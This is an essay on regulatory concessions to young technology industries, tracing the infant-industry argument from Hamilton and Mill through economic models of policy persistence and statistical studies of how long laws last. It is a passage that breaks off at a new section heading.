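# Regulatory Concessions to Young Technology Industries and How Long They Last

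## What a regulatory concession to a young industry is, and how its survival can be counted

A government grants a regulatory concession when it relaxes, waives, postpones or never applies a rule for one industry, while comparable activities must obey it. New technology industries often receive concessions on the ground that they are too young to bear the ordinary burden. Their firms are small, nobody yet knows how courts or inspectors will treat the product, and strict rules might kill it before its uses become clear. By that reasoning, the concession is no longer justified once the industry has matured. How often do governments then reconsider it?

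How long concessions last matters to any legislator whom a new industry asks for lenient treatment, as AI developers do now. If concessions usually come up for review and shrink as the industry grows, granting one is a low-risk experiment, because a mistake would last only a few years. If they usually stay, a vote to wait and see is in practice a vote on the long-run law, and the legislator should either judge it as such or specify in the bill how the concession ends.

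### The argument in its original form

Economists call the underlying idea the infant-industry argument, and it began with tariffs. Hamilton sent his *Report on Manufactures* to the House of Representatives in December 1791, when he was Secretary of the Treasury. He granted that duties on foreign goods can raise prices, but he expected a temporary rise followed by a permanent fall, as home producers, who avoided the cost of shipping, competed with each other. He also favoured bounties (direct subsidies) for new undertakings. He thought them doubtful policy for long-established manufactures, because an industry that still needed them probably faced some natural obstacle to success.

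Irwin found in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"* that Congress adopted virtually all of Hamilton's tariff recommendations in early 1792, but his proposed bounties failed to win support. Bounties require public spending, while tariffs raise revenue. Waiving a rule also requires no public spending, which may be part of why legislators find it easy to do.

The German economist Friedrich List developed the case at book length in *The National System of Political Economy*. He held that a country with the means to manufacture, but held back by a more advanced foreign rival, could justly restrict imports until its own industry no longer had reason to fear competition. After that he allowed only as much protection as was necessary to guard the industry "in its very roots", a phrase vague enough to justify keeping a duty for a long time. List also reports the stricter view of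 the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who would protect an industry only if it was likely to stand alone within a few years, much as a shoemaker's apprentice can count on his parents for only a few years.

John Stuart Mill turned the idea into a set of conditions. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, rejected protection in general but allowed one exception on purely economic grounds. A country may lag in some trade only because it started later, and no private firm will bear the losses of teaching a workforce what foreigners already know. A temporary duty might then be the least inconvenient way for the nation to pay for the lesson. There had to be good grounds for thinking that the industry would in time "be able to dispense with it", and producers were never to expect the duty to outlast a fair trial. An edition from after 1862 goes further and asks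 for a strict time limit and a duty that declines in its later years, on the model of a patent. (Mill eventually withdrew the advice, though on practical and not theoretical grounds, according to a letter in The Spectator (1911).)

An industry can meet all of these conditions and still have been a bad bargain, as the economist Charles Francis Bastable saw. In *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, a recorded conversation, the economist Panagariya dates this point to 1887 and explains in modern terms that later profits must outweigh today's losses in present value, that is, after allowing for interest. Suppose a duty costs buyers $10 million a year for ten years, after which the industry needs no help and saves the country $5 million a year forever. This would satisfy Mill, but at 5 percent interest the cost is worth about $77 million today and the gain about $61 million,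 so the country loses. At 3 percent, the cost is about $85 million and the gain about $124 million, so it gains overall.

Together, these conditions are called the Mill–Bastable test. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, calls the test clear and intuitive but hard to apply, because both costs and benefits change as the industry learns. In his model, unit cost falls as the industry's cumulative output grows, then settles at its long-run level once that output passes a threshold. Each firm ignores what other firms learn from its production, so the industry produces too little. If a planner can adjust the help freely, and the learning period is short enough to ignore interest, the best subsidy per unit equals the gap between current and long-run unit cost. This subsidy shrinks as the industry learns and reaches zero when the learning stops. Some industries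 that would learn are still not worth protecting.

Melitz notes that governments may in practice find it costly or impossible to adjust their help as an industry develops, possibly because interest groups have captured the process once the policy exists. This gives quotas an advantage in his model, because a fixed limit on imports protects the industry less as home costs fall, whereas a tariff or subsidy stays the same until the government decides to lower it.

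Free traders mostly replied that a duty, once in place, was unlikely to be removed. Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, a later book with the same title as Mill's, fully admitted the force of this appeal to experience but called it a political argument that tacitly conceded the economic case. Bastable, in *Commerce of Nations*, judged the whole case "more a conceivable than practical example" of wise protection. Both positions rest heavily on what governments actually do, which can be checked.

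### From tariffs to rules

In a passage reprinted as *National Economy*, List described protection as a guarantee against losses for people who put capital and talent into new branches of industry. A liability shield, a law that bars or caps lawsuits against a class of companies for certain harms, fits that description better than a tariff does. Grey's *Removing Torts* (2025) studies American laws that take away the right to sue over injuries. Grey names the wish to foster "fledgling industries" among the motives for these laws, and cites scholars who argue that unmanageable uncertainty about liability holds back new products.

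Much of the same economic logic applies to regulatory concessions. Sidgwick worried that a pioneer would train workers and build trade connections, and that later rivals without those costs would compete its profit away. The first company to sell a new kind of product may likewise fight the lawsuits that settle the law for everyone after it.

Protective duties and liability shields, however, burden different people. Sidgwick describes a protective duty as a special tax on those who consume the article, though they at least get the article. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, moves the loss from an injury to whoever caused it, as Grey explains. A liability shield leaves that loss with the injured person, who may be a bystander who never bought the product. Waiving a rule can also benefit bystanders, because a rule that delays a safer car leads to injuries too.

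A concession on safety or liability also does more damage than a tariff if it lasts too long. Hamilton and List both expected competition among home producers to lower prices while the duty was still in place, so a forgotten tariff might do buyers little harm. (Bastable answered that there was no evidence for this, and that if prices did fall the duty would no longer be needed.) People injured by an unsafe product have no comparable automatic protection. If the rate of harm per customer stays the same, a waiver that covers ten thousand customers at the start covers ten thousand times as much harm when there are a hundred million. Grey stresses that lawsuits also help expose substandard conduct, so a shield can hold back evidence that a later review would need. Grey finds that shields have generally reduced liability, but that the need for them and their costs have been harder to measure.

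### The forms a concession takes

| Form | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | Bars or caps lawsuits for certain harms | In 1996 Congress protected internet platforms from most claims over what their users post |
| Exemption from a regime | Keeps a set of rules for others but excuses one industry | In 1983 the US telecommunications regulator excused online services from charges that long-distance telephone companies paid to local ones |
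| Voluntary scheme in place of a duty | Invites companies to do what it might have required | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers developers of genetically engineered crops a safety consultation before sale |
| Enforcement discretion | Asserts a power over an activity and chooses not to use it | For decades the FDA left alone most medical tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself |
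| Moratorium | Forbids rules or taxes of some kind, usually for a stated time | In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years |
| Permissive default | Lets a practice go ahead unless the affected person acts to stop it | For most of the web's history, American sites could track any visitor who had not opted out |

The definition needs a comparison, and people can dispute which one is right. For example, lawyers may disagree about whether a website that carries a stranger's libel is more like a newspaper or a bookshop, and the size of the concession depends on which comparison is right.

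The forms also differ in who has to act to end them. Only a new law can repeal a statutory shield. An agency can usually end its enforcement discretion by itself, although a court may then rule that the agency never had the power it had chosen not to use. A moratorium with an expiry date ends if nobody does anything. A shield may therefore last ten years because the legislature did nothing, while a three-year moratorium lasts that long only if the legislature votes to extend it at least once.

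### Four outcomes and how to count them

A concession counts as *reviewed* if an authority able to change it formally reconsidered it. For example, a legislature voted on a bill to amend it, an agency opened a proceeding, or a court ruled on how much of it should remain in force. Hearings, critical reports and bills that died in committee do not count, however much attention they drew.

*Renewed* means that such an authority extended a concession that would otherwise have lapsed, or reconsidered it and kept it. Inaction does not count as renewal. *Narrowed* means that the ordinary rule now applies to some of the companies, activities or harms the concession covered, but not all. *Withdrawn* means that the ordinary rule now applies to the industry. This can happen through repeal, through a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or through a trigger,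 a measurable event such as a sales volume at which the concession ends without a new vote.

One concession can have several outcomes. Congress might renew an exemption twice and later narrow it, and a sound count includes each event with its date. A lapse on the expiry date counts as a withdrawal even if nobody held a review. If a court or a later government cancels a withdrawal before it takes effect, only the review counts. Extending an old concession to a new product does not create a second concession, because otherwise one long-lived law could account for half the entries.

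Events after the industry matured matter most, so the count needs a way to date maturity. Mill asked whether the industry could do without help, and List asked whether it still had competition to fear. Melitz dates maturity to the point where costs stop falling with experience. None of these is easy to observe, and a software company may keep learning for as long as it exists. Melitz assumes that learning ends, and that it lasts "on the order of years, not decades", which is at least a rough guide.

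A more workable approach is to ask whether the industry has overcome the weakness its advocates cited when they asked for help. If they said that firms could not afford to comply, the industry is mature once its leading firms earn steady profits well above the cost of compliance. If they said that nobody understood the risks, it is mature once insurers and courts have enough experience to put a price on them. If there is no record of a particular weakness, sustained profits and everyday use can serve as the test. Firms that already operate under the stricter rule in another country provide a useful check. A mature industry will still have newcomers, but their difficulties are a reason to limit the concession to small firms rather than keep it for all.

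### Where a count can go wrong

Well-known examples of concessions are mostly survivors, because people still debate and study a concession that shelters a large industry, while one that expired quietly after four years may have left little more than a line in the statute book. It helps to start instead from lists compiled for another purpose. Grey cites a list of federal laws that shield businesses and individuals from lawsuits, compiled by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The list includes the National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976 and the Y2K Act, which dealt with computer failures at the turn of the millennium, alongside laws that people still fight over.

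The same list shows that legislators also grant concessions for reasons other than an industry's youth. It includes protections for food donors, volunteers and gun makers, none of them a young industry, and Congress shielded the airlines because of the emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Even when the industry is young, legislators may also have cared about free speech or national defence. If that second reason still holds, the concession can outlast the industry's youth without having been forgotten. It would be a mistake to count such a concession as one that legislators neglected to remove, but it would also be a mistake to leave it out, because supporters may still have won the deciding votes by arguing that the industry was fragile.

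A long-lived concession may be a success, though it is tempting to treat every old one as a failure. It may last thirty years because legislators examined it and found it working, because nobody reviewed it, or because the companies it protected defeated every attempt to change it. The record of reviews can show whether anybody examined it, but distinguishing a renewal made on the merits from one won by lobbying also takes separate evidence on whether the industry needed the help. Bastable warned against the opposite mistake with protective duties, which is to take an established industry as proof that the duty was worth its price. He added that this is hard to work out even after the duty has gone, since the same gains might have come on easier terms without it.

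## Models of why temporary help becomes permanent

Mill changed his mind about his exception for young industries after seeing how politicians used it. Bonar's *John Stuart Mill on Infant Industries* traces the change through Mill's letters. In May 1865, Mill wrote to Henry Soden of Melbourne, in the colony of Victoria, where the assembly had just passed a system of import duties. He protested that he had meant something much narrower. Investors starting a particular industry would first have to satisfy the legislature that they could probably match the price of the import once they had trained their workers. The legislature might then grant a moderate duty for ten years, "or, at the very most, twenty", which would fall during the later years and expire at the end.

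The following February he objected that American protectionists were quoting him too. He told the London representative of the Chicago Tribune that the manufacturers of New England and Pennsylvania had already had ample time to learn. If American cotton or iron still needed a duty, he said, this was complete proof that they should not have one. A legislature that followed this rule would treat an industry's request for more time as a reason to deny the extension.

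By December 1868 Mill doubted that legislatures would behave like this. He wrote to Archibald Michie of Victoria that even temporary protection creates private interests, which combine to turn a passing expedient "into a permanent institution", as they had in the United States. He still thought a temporary duty was probably the best form of help if it stayed temporary, but he no longer trusted that it would. He now leaned towards an annual grant from the treasury, which he thought much less likely to continue indefinitely. The likely reason is that the legislature has to vote the money for a grant again each year, whereas a duty stays until somebody repeals it.

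*Mill and Protection*, a 1906 letter in The Spectator, reports that Victoria's infant industries never matured and kept asking for more protection. The letter is weak evidence because it was arguing against a contemporary tariff campaign, but many economists have since held the same view, and some have tried to explain the pattern.

### How moving in changes what a firm will pay

Mill gave the usual explanation, which is that those who benefit from a policy organise to defend it. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, call this seriously incomplete. If an industry can organise well enough to keep a policy, it could presumably have organised well enough to obtain it. The policy would then exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. A complete explanation has to show how introducing a policy changes the later contest over it.

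In this model, temporary help can become permanent because firms invest to benefit from the policy, and the investment makes the policy worth more to them. In each of two periods, a firm chooses whether to operate inside or outside the sector that the policy favours. The policy could be a subsidy or a regulation that raises profits. For a regulatory concession, entering the sector could mean designing a product that makes sense only while the ordinary rule does not apply.

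Suppose the firm earns 10 per period outside the favoured sector. Inside, it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it. Moving costs 3 in either direction. The policy costs citizens 10 in each period when the firm is inside. At the start of the second period, a policy-maker decides whether the policy will be in force, and the firm can offer a political contribution in return for it. This policy-maker values a unit of contributions as much as a unit of public wealth, meaning the firm's profits plus citizens' gains or losses.

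| At the start of the second period | Firm still outside | Firm already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 14 − 3 = 11 | 14 |
| Firm's profit without the policy | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Most the firm would pay | 1 | 7 |
| Public wealth with the policy | 11 − 10 = 1 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Public wealth without the policy | 10 | 7 |
| Least the policy-maker would accept | 9 | 3 |
| Outcome | No policy | Policy in force |

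Moving in raises the most the firm would pay for the policy by 6, twice the moving cost, because the firm has already paid to enter and would have to pay again to leave. The policy-maker's price falls by the same amount, because sending the firm back would waste another 3. Even an official who cares a good deal about the public therefore has less reason to end the policy than to have refused it at the start.

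Whether the firm moves in depends on what the government did in the first period. If the policy was in force, a firm that began outside earns 22 by moving in (14 in each of the two periods, less 3 for the move and 3 for the contribution) and 20 by staying out, so it moves in. If the policy was not in force, moving in would earn the firm only 14 over the two periods, so it stays out and later finds the policy not worth buying. The policy is therefore in force in the second period only if the government introduced it in the first.

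The example assumes that the policy-maker values contributions and public wealth equally, but with the same profits and costs, the result holds for any policy-maker who would give up more than 0.6 and at most 9 units of public wealth for one unit of contributions. A more scrupulous official would let the policy end, and a more corrupt one would grant it regardless of history. The result also requires a moving cost. If moving were free, the firm would pay at most 4 wherever it was, less than the 6 the policy-maker would require.

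Coate and Morris also allow for a temporary public reason to help, which is the usual case for a young industry. Suppose the firm's presence brings citizens a benefit of 15, but only in the first period, and the policy costs them 10 per period. Helping for one period leaves them 5 better off, but if the policy persists for a second, they pay 20 in all and end up 5 worse off. In some versions of the model, a policy-maker refuses help that would make everybody better off if it were temporary, because it would not end. A reliable way to end concessions could therefore make legislators more willing to grant them.

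The same mechanism can also make a temporary suspension permanent. Coate and Morris consider a lender, such as the World Bank, that offers a government a loan if it suspends the policy for one period. The firm moves out and may then no longer find the policy worth paying for. By the same reasoning, a short gap in a concession could end it permanently.

### Deadlines that governments do not enforce

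A government might hope to avoid all this by announcing an end date at the start. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent if the government would choose it today but will not want to carry it out when the date arrives.

The economist Tornell argued in 1991 that firms invest too little so that their protection will be renewed. *Impatience, International Competitiveness, and Political Constraints* (Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg, 2004) quotes him as saying that such a firm "gains a renewal of future protection" and saves the cost of capital, though it gives up the benefit of lower costs. Suppose modernising costs 5 and brings savings worth 8, while a renewed duty is worth 6. A firm that modernises gains 3, and a firm that stays backward gains 6. An industry that was expected to pass the Mill–Bastable test could therefore fail it, because the help removes the reason to improve.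 Tornell found that paying subsidies only to firms that invest does not solve the problem.

Matsuyama (1990), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, modelled a government that protects a firm and uses the prospect of opening the market to make it invest. Matsuyama found an equilibrium in which the best temporary protection works as planned, and neither side could gain at any stage by changing its strategy alone. But this equilibrium is not renegotiation-proof, because both sides would sometimes prefer to abandon the plan together. If the deadline arrives and the firm has not invested, opening the market may hurt the country as well as the firm, so they have reason to agree on another grace period. A firm that foresees this has little reason to fear the deadline.

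This kind of failure can happen without lobbying. Staiger and Tabellini (1987), in *Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection*, modeled a benevolent government that wants to redistribute income. Protection redistributes more when it comes as a surprise, so the government is tempted to grant it unexpectedly. The policy it can stick to provides too much protection.

*Time Consistency, Learning by Doing and Infant-Industry Protection* (Leahy and Neary, 1994) models a firm with the opposite incentive from the firm in Tornell's model. One home firm, whose costs fall with experience, competes against foreign firms over two periods. The government subsidises the home firm to win profits from the foreign ones, and gives it a larger subsidy if its costs are lower. If the government can commit to both periods' subsidies at the start, faster learning justifies a larger early subsidy. If it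 cannot, the firm produces too much early on, partly to attract more help later, and the government restrains it by cutting the early subsidy.

With one foreign rival and no discounting of the future, Leahy and Neary's formula implies that the early subsidy becomes a tax if learning is fast enough, meaning that a unit of early output lowers later cost by more than half as much as a unit of extra supply lowers the price. The mature firm then receives more help than the infant did. But total welfare is the same with and without commitment, so the larger subsidy for the mature firm doesn't indicate waste in this model. Whether an industry stays weak to keep its help, as in Tornell's model, or grows strong to get more, as in Leahy and Neary's, will depend on which of the two its government rewards.

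Other models give more hopeful results. Miravete, in *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing*, found that learning by doing is enough on its own to overcome the government's inability to commit to its tariff. This result may differ from Tornell's because a firm can postpone buying a machine, but a firm that learns by doing improves whenever it produces. Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang (2022), in *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection*, found that the best policy is time-consistent if everyone knows whether the industry has reached low costs, but not if only the industry knows. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg report that Wright (1995) found the commitment problem persists even when costs are public, so economists have not settled the point.

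In Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg's own model, the firms know exactly when the market will open. Sufficiently patient firms adopt the new technology in time, and temporary protection works. Impatient firms ignore the profits they could make after the deadline and have to close when it comes. Even a credible deadline can fail if the government sets it too early for firms to finish installing the technology, because then the patient ones close too.

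The motivating case is the Mexican textile industry. Around 1911, one of its most modern firms could match English cloth prices. Employers and unions then agreed on a contract, legally binding from 1927, that limited each weaver to six looms, although a weaver could tend twenty automatic looms. They ratified the terms repeatedly, with few changes before 1972, and the government raised tariffs to keep the arrangement going. When it cut tariffs after 1985, few of these firms survived. The labour contract probably did more than the tariff to keep the mills backward, but the tariff let firms afford the contract. Each delay in cutting it made the eventual opening to imports more dangerous.

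Several of these economists suggest that a government needs an outside constraint, such as an international trade treaty, to make its threat credible. Domestic concessions often lack one, because the legislature that sets a deadline can usually postpone it.

### Losses without profits

A privilege can be hard to end even when its current holders make nothing from it. Tullock (1975) argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that the gains from many government programmes go to the people who are in the industry when the programme begins. Taxi licences are a common example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, so that a licence adds $50,000 a year to its owner's income. At 5 percent interest, buyers will pay about $1 million for one. The first owners make a large profit, but a later buyer gives up $50,000 a year in interest to earn the extra $50,000. If the city abolishes the limit, this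 buyer loses $1 million, even though the profit went to the first owner.

According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, one New York taxi licence sold for $1.26 million, and licence prices in the city rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013.

Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, extended the idea to benefits that nobody can buy or sell. The first graduates of South Carolina's state university gained because degrees were scarce. More students enrolled until, by Tullock's account, a degree was worth no more than going straight to work. The university then cost the state money without making students better off, yet closing it would have hurt those already enrolled. Tullock reasons this out without measuring it, and he ignores whatever the public gains from educated people.

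Ending a wasteful programme should free enough money to compensate everyone who loses from the change. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, explains that such deals are rare because the programme's beneficiaries cannot rely on a promise of compensation. Once they give up their privilege, they lose their bargaining power, and a later government may stop paying.

### Voters who do not know whether they would gain

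*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains inertia without lobbyists or sunk costs. In its main example, scaled here to 100 voters, a reform would gain $30 for each of the 40 people who work in one sector. Of the 60 who work in the other, 20 would move successfully and also gain $30 each, while the remaining 40 would lose $30 each. The reform would benefit 60 people and produce a net gain of $600. But nobody in the larger sector knows who the 20 will be, so each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining $30 and a two-in-three chance of losing $30, an expected loss of $10. They vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 people would have supported it afterwards.

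Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that most of them later regret. They then find out who lost, and can vote again. When they reject a reform, they learn nothing about who would have gained or lost, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of businesses that later became its staunchest defenders.

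This bias works against granting a concession, but once the concession is in force, it works against repeal, because it is unclear who would gain. Restoring a right to sue, for example, would help people who will be injured some years from now and do not yet know it.

Ciccone's reply, *Resistance to Reform* (1998), showed that uncertainty can also help a reform to pass and to last. If a minority will gain a lot and a majority will lose a little, each voter may hope to be among the winners, and voters may pass a reform they would have rejected had they known who would gain. Some workers then move into the sector that benefits and vote to keep the reform. This resembles the mechanism in Coate and Morris, with workers' votes in place of a firm's money. It works even if the workers could return to their old sector at no cost, because once the reform is in force they compare the two sectors at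 the new prices. A concession that draws in many workers could therefore survive an open vote.

### Who else might lobby

Coate and Morris acknowledge that their theory depends critically on the assumption that only the firm lobbies. They defend this assumption by arguing that each citizen loses too little to make organising worthwhile. If the citizens in the worked example did organise, they would offer up to 10 to stop the policy, while the firm already inside could offer no more than 7 to keep it, so the policy would end whatever had happened before.

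The assumption fits a tariff that adds a few pence to the price of cloth. It is less safe for regulatory concessions, which often take money from another industry. Telephone companies lose fees when an online service is excused from paying them, and shops must charge a tax that their online rivals do not. Both have lobbyists. Injured people are harder to organise, though lawyers who would represent them have a financial interest in restoring the right to sue. An industry with an organised opponent may still keep its concession, but it will have to win the argument or outspend the other side.

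The favoured firms may also fail to organise. Suppose seven firms would each pay up to 1 to keep the policy, and the policy-maker requires 3. Together they would gain 7, but a firm that expects the others to offer nothing will also offer nothing, because it would not pay 3 alone. Coate and Morris show that both this failure and successful joint lobbying are possible equilibria, and their model does not predict which will occur. A trade association, or a merger wave that leaves a few large firms, makes success more likely, and an industry often acquires both as it matures.

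They also assume that the official's preferences stay the same. Voters who dislike the policy might elect someone less willing to trade public wealth for contributions, and the policy could then end. The official might also find a cheaper way to help the firm. In the example, the policy costs citizens 10 to give the established firm a benefit of 7. A cash payment of 7 would satisfy the firm and save citizens 3. Coate and Morris find that such payments can replace the policy if there is a limit to the cost the official will impose on citizens. But a payment would appear in the budget every year, as Mill's grant would have, unlike the cost of a waived rule.

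A concession could also last without any lobbying at all, simply because the public stops paying attention to it.

### What each model predicts about which concessions last

| Explanation | Concessions most likely to last | Concessions most likely to end |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment (Coate and Morris) | Those around which a few large firms have built products that are costly to change | Those that firms could give up cheaply, or that hurt an organised rival |
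| Deadlines without credibility (Matsuyama, Tornell) | Those whose end date the same legislature can postpone | Those that end under a treaty or by the decision of some other outside body |
| Gains built into prices (Tullock) | Limited licences and other privileges that later owners have paid for | Those whose savings competition has passed on to customers |
| Uncertainty about who gains (Fernandez and Rodrik) | Those whose repeal would help people who cannot yet identify themselves | Those where repeal elsewhere has already shown who gains |

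Most of these entries extend models of trade policy to regulatory concessions, though the economists who developed the models did not test them on such cases. Coate and Morris, however, directly predict that a policy should last longer when firms have invested more in it. The last part of Tullock's row is uncertain, because customers who benefit from low prices may defend a concession as firmly as its owners would.

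The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a concession with an expiry date. In the sunk-investment model, the industry must win a new decision to keep the concession. It will probably succeed if its firms are few and heavily invested, but a scattered industry may not organise in time. Tornell's argument predicts renewal for industries that have done little to prepare for the ordinary rule, because their unreadiness persuades the legislature to give them longer. If lawmakers renew mainly for industries that could already comply, sunk investment or political strength is the better explanation.

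The models also differ over whether the government can tell when an industry has matured. In the model of Ravikumar and colleagues, public information about costs makes the best policy time-consistent, which favours a trigger that outsiders can check, such as sales. Melitz's quota needs no such measurement, because its protection shrinks as home costs fall. In Coate and Morris's model, better information would change little, since the policy-maker already knows exactly what the policy costs and keeps it because the firm will pay enough.

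## Statistical studies of how long laws last

The economic models explain how a concession could outlive its purpose, but they don't estimate how often this happens. The main statistical studies of how long laws last cover laws, programmes and ballot measures of every kind, and none focuses on concessions to young industries. They therefore give at most a rough base rate for concessions.

Even the base rate of survival is easy to get wrong. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found that the government had abolished only 27 of the 421. But his lists left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so they missed many short-lived agencies. A high survival rate also doesn't show that passing a law made much difference. A popular law may last because people like it, and a later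 legislature would probably have passed it anyway.

### Referendums decided by a few votes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided both problems in a 2023 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. He traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Because he drew the list from election results, it includes policies that soon disappeared and policies that never became law.

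Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. His cases were votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50 percent. Suppose one measure wins 50.5 percent of the vote and another 49.5 percent. Only the first becomes law, although the two were almost equally popular and a rainy polling day might have reversed either result. Across hundreds of such votes, the narrow winners and losers should be alike on average in everything except the outcome. If many more of the winners are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason.

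A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed, whose supporters had won on a later attempt. The gap was already a little over 40 points after 20 years and about the same after 40 and 100, so most of the later wins came in the first two decades.

The 80 percent figure is the closest thing to a base rate for concessions that a legislature has written into law. If the losses were spread evenly over the century, a little over 0.2 percent of these policies would disappear each year. The 40-point gap measures how much the original decision mattered. Of every 100 policies that barely passed, about 20 are gone after a century, about 40 would have become law eventually even if they had first failed, and about 40 are in force only because they narrowly passed the original vote.

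Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people change their minds in response to a policy. Voters in the two groups of cases therefore probably want similar things today, but they live under different laws. He concludes that many policies are in place, or absent, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

The results also suggest that a concession's chance of surviving depends on its form. A liability shield written into a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it, and only about 20% of measures that narrowly passed were no longer in force a century later. A concession that exists because nobody ever applied a rule lasts until the legislature adopts one. About 40% of measures that narrowly failed were eventually adopted, but these already had organised supporters who had almost won once, so a rule that nobody has yet proposed is less likely to be adopted. Freitas-Groff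 estimates, on a fairly strong assumption, that running a successful campaign for a policy raises its chance of being in force later by around 60 percentage points, more than tipping an existing close vote does.

Most laws don't pass narrowly, so it matters whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Results looked similar in states that require a supermajority. In a simulation, the effect of passing a measure with more than 55 percent support was about a quarter smaller after a century, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually. Freitas-Groff also found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

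### Why the narrow winners stay

Freitas-Groff tested whether these policies last because they are too trivial to bother repealing. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on the state budget. Neither measure predicted how long the effect of the vote would last. The vote's effect grew when he dropped policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such laws. It also looked similar across subjects and the political spectrum.

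The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop paying attention. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot when interest in the issue is unusually high. Interest then tends to return to normal, and few people will spend time or money reopening the question. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, describes a game-theoretic model based on this idea.

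If this is right, issues that hold the public's interest should be reopened more often, and he found signs that they are. The vote's effect did not last as long when a policy directly affected more people, or when its subject had received more news coverage before the election season. The difference was modest, so fading attention is probably not the only explanation, though it is the best supported. He found little or no evidence that a policy leads to further steps in the same direction or provokes a backlash.

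Policies that could be adjusted by degrees also persisted less. Freitas-Groff saw this with taxes, and he found that proposals defeated in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Some concessions leave plenty of room for such compromises, since a legislature can raise a cap on damages or lower the size at which a company loses its exemption. Complete immunity from lawsuits seems to leave less room, although a legislature can turn it into a safe harbor by attaching conditions.

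His measure misses some of these bargains because he counts a policy as in force if any version of it remains. A concession that had lost half its scope could still count as in force. The 80 percent figure is therefore much better evidence of how often policies are withdrawn than of how often they are narrowed.

### Federal laws and programmes

Research on Congress at first seems to contradict this. In work that led to Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010), the researchers followed federal programmes through their later budgets and closures. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Berry and Howell examined all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found remarkably high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. These were more common when control of Congress passed from one party to the other,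 and closures spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. Howell rejected the common belief that laws are "basically immortal" once enacted.

Much of the difference probably arises because legislators looking for savings will find a spending programme in the budget, but not an exemption from a rule. This fits Mill's guess that an annual grant would be easier to end than a duty. The comparison is not a clean test of that guess, since federal programmes and state ballot measures differ in many other ways, but it does suggest that how often programmes end is a poor guide to how long concessions last.

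Estimates of how long laws last also depend on what counts as repeal. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa searched a legal database for formal repeals of provisions in landmark federal laws enacted between 1951 and 2006. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), he reported that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. If concessions follow the same pattern, their risk of repeal will start to fall at about the time many young industries have matured.

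But Ragusa counted a law as repealed if it lost a single provision. By that definition, he estimated a 52 percent chance of some repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in the next two-year Congress if Republicans won only the House of Representatives. If they controlled the whole government after 2012, he put the chance at 69 percent for the Congress that followed. He said the estimates were high largely because the law was so big, with an assumed 1,300 provisions, and he thought complete repeal was unlikely. A short statute that grants one exemption has far fewer provisions to lose.

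Repeals of whole laws, or of their central parts, are much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, describe searching newspapers and reference works for major repeals between 1877 and 2012. In the underlying paper, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, they counted eighty-nine, or about two every three years. This kind of search will find repeals that people fought over but is likely to miss obscure exemptions that Congress quietly removed.

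These repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has recently returned from a long time in the minority. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal, according to the model. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

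A concession is therefore more likely to be repealed if one party enacted it over the other's objections. Many concessions to young industries have support from both parties, because both want to be seen helping a promising technology, so a party that regains its majority will not have promised to repeal them.

Congress can also change a law without repealing any of it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends significant laws and found that those written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, united ones. In a later project, they reported that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government, in which different parties control different branches or chambers. Ragusa, who studied repeals, found instead that laws passed under divided government were more durable, at least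 over a long enough period.

Both findings could be true. A compromise may leave gaps and awkward wording that soon need correction, while giving both parties a reason to keep the law itself. A later Congress may also amend a law to strengthen it or to weaken it, so a high rate of amendment doesn't mean that legislators usually narrow earlier concessions.

Courts can change a law while its text stays the same. Maltzman and Shipan's project also examined how activist judges use ambiguous wording to alter what elected officials had decided. A liability shield might remain in force for thirty years while judges exclude one kind of claim after another from its protection, and a count of repeals would record no change.

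### Strict rules last too

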